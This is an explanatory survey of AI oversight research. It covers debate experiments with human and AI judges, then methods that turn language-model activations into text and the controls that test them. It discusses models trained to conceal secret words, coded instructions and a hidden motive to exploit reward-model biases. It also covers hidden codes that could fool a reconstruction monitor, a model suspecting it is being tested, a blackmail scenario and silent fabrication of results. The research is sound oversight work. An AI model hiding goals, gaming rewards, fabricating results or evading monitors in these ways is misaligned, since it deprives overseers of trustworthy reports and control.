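In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise stronger systems. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

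Researchers often test debate on questions about a long story that only the debaters can read. The judge sees their arguments and the passages they quote, and software confirms that each quotation appears in the story. Suppose the question is whether a character could have left a room. One debater quotes "She locked the door behind him." The quotation passes the check, but the answer it supports may still be wrong. The other debater can then quote a later line in which a visitor notices that the lock has been broken for years.

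The check on quotations resembles data consistency, because it catches invented evidence but not a misleading selection of real evidence. The opponent has to correct the selection, which works well when a short passage can refute a false claim, but less well when the answer depends on the tone of the whole story or on something that never happens in it. For example, no quotation can prove that a letter is never mentioned, so the judge has to trust that the opponent would have found and quoted any mention of it.

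In a 2024 experiment of this kind by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates and 60% without them. Khan's team also compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the answer they argued for was right or wrong.

Recchia and colleagues point out a weakness in that comparison. The experimenters assigned the consultant the right side only half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. A real assistant usually gives the answer it considers right. Researchers call this arrangement open consultancy, and it is much harder to beat. As of their 2025 preprint, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

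In their own experiment with 192 people, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before they questioned the chatbot, which is close to a debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit. The arguments did help on questions that the chatbot had got wrong, which is where an overseer most needs help. The researchers had not planned the analysis that showed this, so the result needs to be replicated. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. In that study, debate also made judges less accurate when the stronger model was right.

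A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues varied how capable the judges and debaters were. More capable judges decided debates better, while more capable debaters made no difference to how often the judge won. Because the questions stayed equally hard throughout, this offers only limited reassurance to people who will have to judge ever stronger systems. Those systems will presumably work on harder questions, for which the judge has less basis for a decision.

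The value of catching errors also depends on how often the model makes them. Suppose that a debate leads the judge to reject 40% of a model's wrong answers, but also 10% of its right ones, and that each question has two options. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge's accuracy will be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5%, slightly better than always accepting the model's answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same judge will be right only 87.5% of the time, compared with 95% for always accepting the model's answer. An overseer might still want the debate, because accuracy counts a needless rejection and an undetected dangerous error equally, and the overseer may consider the second much worse.

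## Turning a language model's internal activity into text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Later layers use these numbers to work out the reply. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one activation has 3,584 numbers. An overseer who could read activations might use them to elicit latent knowledge, which is information the model has computed but left out of its answer, such as a tentative conclusion that someone is testing it.

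Researchers have trained models to describe a language model's activations in words. Nobody has an independent record of what an activation means, so each description is a reconstruction without ground truth. An overseer can check a claim about the text the model was processing, such as "the poem mentions a carrot", against the text itself, but has no record against which to check a claim about what the model was planning.

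### Asking one model about another

LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, gets the missing answers from instructions given to the model being studied. Researchers tell this target model, for example, to act like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. They then give a second model, the describer, those activations and a question about the assistant's tone, and train it to give the answer that follows from the instruction. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes both the instructions and the question-answer pairs.

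In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the describer predicts the words just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply the answers for that task.

The describer is a copy of the target with extra training. Its prompt contains placeholders, and at each one the software adds a recorded activation v to the describer's own activation h:

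h' = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software shrinks v to a fifth of its size before adding it.

### Planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues ran known-answer tests on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty models each hinted at a secret word without ever saying it. Other models tailored their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it, or followed coded instructions without revealing them. The describers had trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the secrets in advance.

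The describer named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three tasks, a method that used no activations did better. It had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

When a describer fails, it usually still gives an answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their describer often guessed wrong and was not trained to express uncertainty, so an overseer would receive many false reports.

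Asking the same question several times helps identify reliable answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers on a secret-word test were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, they got an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 cases, an overseer would get 194 answers, about 11 of them wrong, and no answer for the other 806. The filter can't catch a mistake the describer makes every time.

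### Giving the describer only the text

Suppose a target model reads "United States" and the describer, asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The target may have computed "dollar", or the describer may have recovered "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

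The basic control gives a model the input text and the question, but not the activations. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, a describer trained with LatentQA averaged 64% for one target model and 61% for another. Untrained copies of the same models averaged 64% and 68% in the control. These questions therefore can't be used to determine whether the describer learned anything from the activations that a model couldn't get from the text alone.

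Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn activations back into the input text. An ordinary model answering from this recovered text again averaged about 64% for the first target. The activations therefore contained enough of the input to explain the describer's score.

For a stricter test, they invented people and trained the target, but not the describer, on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a Spanish-sounding name might go with Spain. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third used made-up names and made-up attributes. The table gives accuracy on country of origin.

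| Version | Describer with activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Attributes shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version shows that the describer scored 72% mostly by guessing from names. In the third version, it scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the describer on made-up people whom the target had never encountered. A describer that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but it scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses account for some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the average was 27%, no lower than the 24% when both models had learned the facts, so an overseer could easily have mistaken the describer's knowledge for the target's.

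### Replies to the control

Because the original data were not public, Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test and used it on their more broadly trained describers. Accuracy was about 14% on open models, where an untrained describer scored 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The describers had never trained on these people, so some of the information must have come from the targets' activations. Some describers can therefore do better than the near-zero scores Li and colleagues reported, though most answers in the new test were still wrong.

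A describer's wrong answer may stem from the target model. The targets correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not hold the facts robustly, in which case no describer could read them reliably.

Later tests on safety-related tasks were less favorable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that describers gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when the researchers pushed for specifics. It attributes many apparent successes to describers recovering text from the activations and paraphrasing it.

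Bauer and colleagues found that one poor result was partly an artefact. On yes-or-no questions about whether a model was flattering the user, the describer nearly always answered "no" and so scored 50%. But when one case with flattery and one without were picked at random, the describer gave "yes" a higher probability in the case with flattery 83% of the time.

They also report a case that passes the input-only control. When asked why the target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the describer scored 2.10 out of 5 with the activations of the last 50 tokens, higher than the target model itself scored with the full text. With only the final activation, the describer scored 1.26.

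### From activations to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that unlike LatentQA doesn't need questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. The two train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

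The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 - (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 10 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Anthropic's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

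The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The text's readable style comes from these steps, not from the activations.

Comparing the reconstructed activation with the real one checks data consistency, with the reconstructor as the forward model. A scanner's forward model comes from known physics, whereas the reconstructor is learned from the verbalizer's own text. If the reconstructor produces the same activation whether a description names the right king or the wrong one, the score can't reveal the mistake, much as an MRI measurement can't reveal an error in the null space.

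### What a good score shows about one sentence

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well a reconstructor separates true descriptions from false ones. When the alternatives were descriptions of activations from other conversations, the right description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

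A false claim barely increases the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction almost exactly sideways. The reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real activation, and changing one word moved it by 1.6 degrees. Similarly, someone who stands 22 metres from a tree and steps 1.6 metres sideways is then √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 metres away, 6 centimetres farther than before. In the experiment, a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description of another activation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

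The test covered one small system and counted the verbalizer's own description as true. Verbalizers invent details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50%.

A separate, larger audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), used software to change 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activations. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the description.

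Even a claim that the reconstructor relies on can be false. Suppose the two models come to use "red" to mean blue. The verbalizer writes "red mirror", the reconstructor returns the numbers for a blue mirror, and the reconstruction gets an excellent score. Dingeto found such private codes in all five standard training runs on simple artificial stories whose content was known exactly. Testing with a separately trained reconstructor revealed the codes, because that reconstructor had never learned them.

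Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in Anthropic's systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against codes based on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against a code in which "red" means blue, since the code might survive when "red" is translated as "rouge". A separately trained reconstructor would be a stronger test.

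### Invented details

The verbalizers also make claims that anyone can refute by reading the input. One described a line about wearing a white jacket when the input was a couplet about a carrot. Another named a source that didn't appear in its input, a passage on Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued.

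Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims by the verbalizer, which turns a language model's internal activity into text. They had a language model reward accurate claims and penalize false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with this supervision described a "likely university setting". Supervising only a short final phase of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

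The judge in that training could check claims about the text and about what was likely to come next. It neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. Better accuracy on the text may carry over to those claims, but the training doesn't directly encourage them to be accurate.

### Suspicion of being tested

Some findings have led researchers to independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led Anthropic's researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

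When descriptions of Claude's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test, there was no record to check them against. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such signs appeared on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed level. Artificially strengthening or weakening the model's internal representation of being tested also changed how often the signs appeared, in the expected direction.

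In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that the model would produce the same pattern if it were representing that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Their objection is sound, because all three comparisons could change these features along with any belief about being tested. The results are good evidence that the descriptions track some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't show that this difference is a belief.

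The method also missed cases where Claude openly wrote that it suspected a test. In a scenario that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, this suspicion appeared more often in its written reasoning than in the descriptions. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens per transcript, but the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens next to where Claude had written it.

### A hidden goal

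Anthropic's most demanding known-answer test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these behaviors. With the autoencoder but no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

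This is an improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered. Text from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had chosen the successful layer using earlier work on the same model, which an auditor wouldn't have for an unfamiliar model.

Li and colleagues' concern also applies here. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the planted motive, so its own weights contained traces of the fictitious study, and it could have mentioned reward models from its own knowledge. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned, because the target learned the same things. But it weakens the evidence that the target was using that knowledge when it added the chocolate.

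### Controls and open questions

Researchers can reduce this problem by training the describer first and then planting the secret in a copy of the target. Karvonen and colleagues did this, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that it is practical for autoencoders too, since they lost little explained variance on lightly retrained versions of the original model. High explained variance doesn't guarantee that their descriptions would include the new secret, so researchers still have to count correct answers.

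Any claim that a description reveals something hidden should come with an input-only control, and the result of that control depends on who reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. It was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen3-8B couldn't readily report, though an overseer with a stronger model wouldn't have needed them.

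Testers should also include innocent cases. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete and kept the ones in which it silently made up a result. They checked whether descriptions of the invented passage mentioned fabrication. On transcripts without fabrication, about 1% of descriptions raised a false alarm. At that rate, if 1 transcript in 1,000 contained a fabrication and each transcript were described once, there would be about ten false alarms for each real case, even if the descriptions caught every fabrication.

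Reporting only the reconstruction score is no longer enough for autoencoders. Tests with one-claim alternatives and a separately trained reconstructor show whether individual sentences matter and whether their words have their usual meaning. Dingeto also proposes training the target model itself so that chosen facts remain readable by a probe, a simple classifier that works directly on activations. In a small model, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an accuracy of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy was 0.95 when an adversary edited the descriptions to include false claims while still getting a high reconstruction score. The probe provides a second measurement, but only of facts that developers chose in advance.

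Researchers can also edit a description, convert the original and edited versions into activations, and add the difference to the target model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model that gave even numbers because its prompt offered a reward for them. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions, and the model then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited content affected the choice, but point out that the result would be the same whether the edit changed a belief about the reward or a representation of the instructions.

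None of these controls can establish that a model without a planted secret is hiding nothing. If a description doesn't mention a motive, the motive may be absent, the activation may not contain it, or the verbalizer may have missed it. In a 2026 study led by Adam Karvonen, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, researchers predicted whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Several methods that use activations, including autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing, who cite the study, think the activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.
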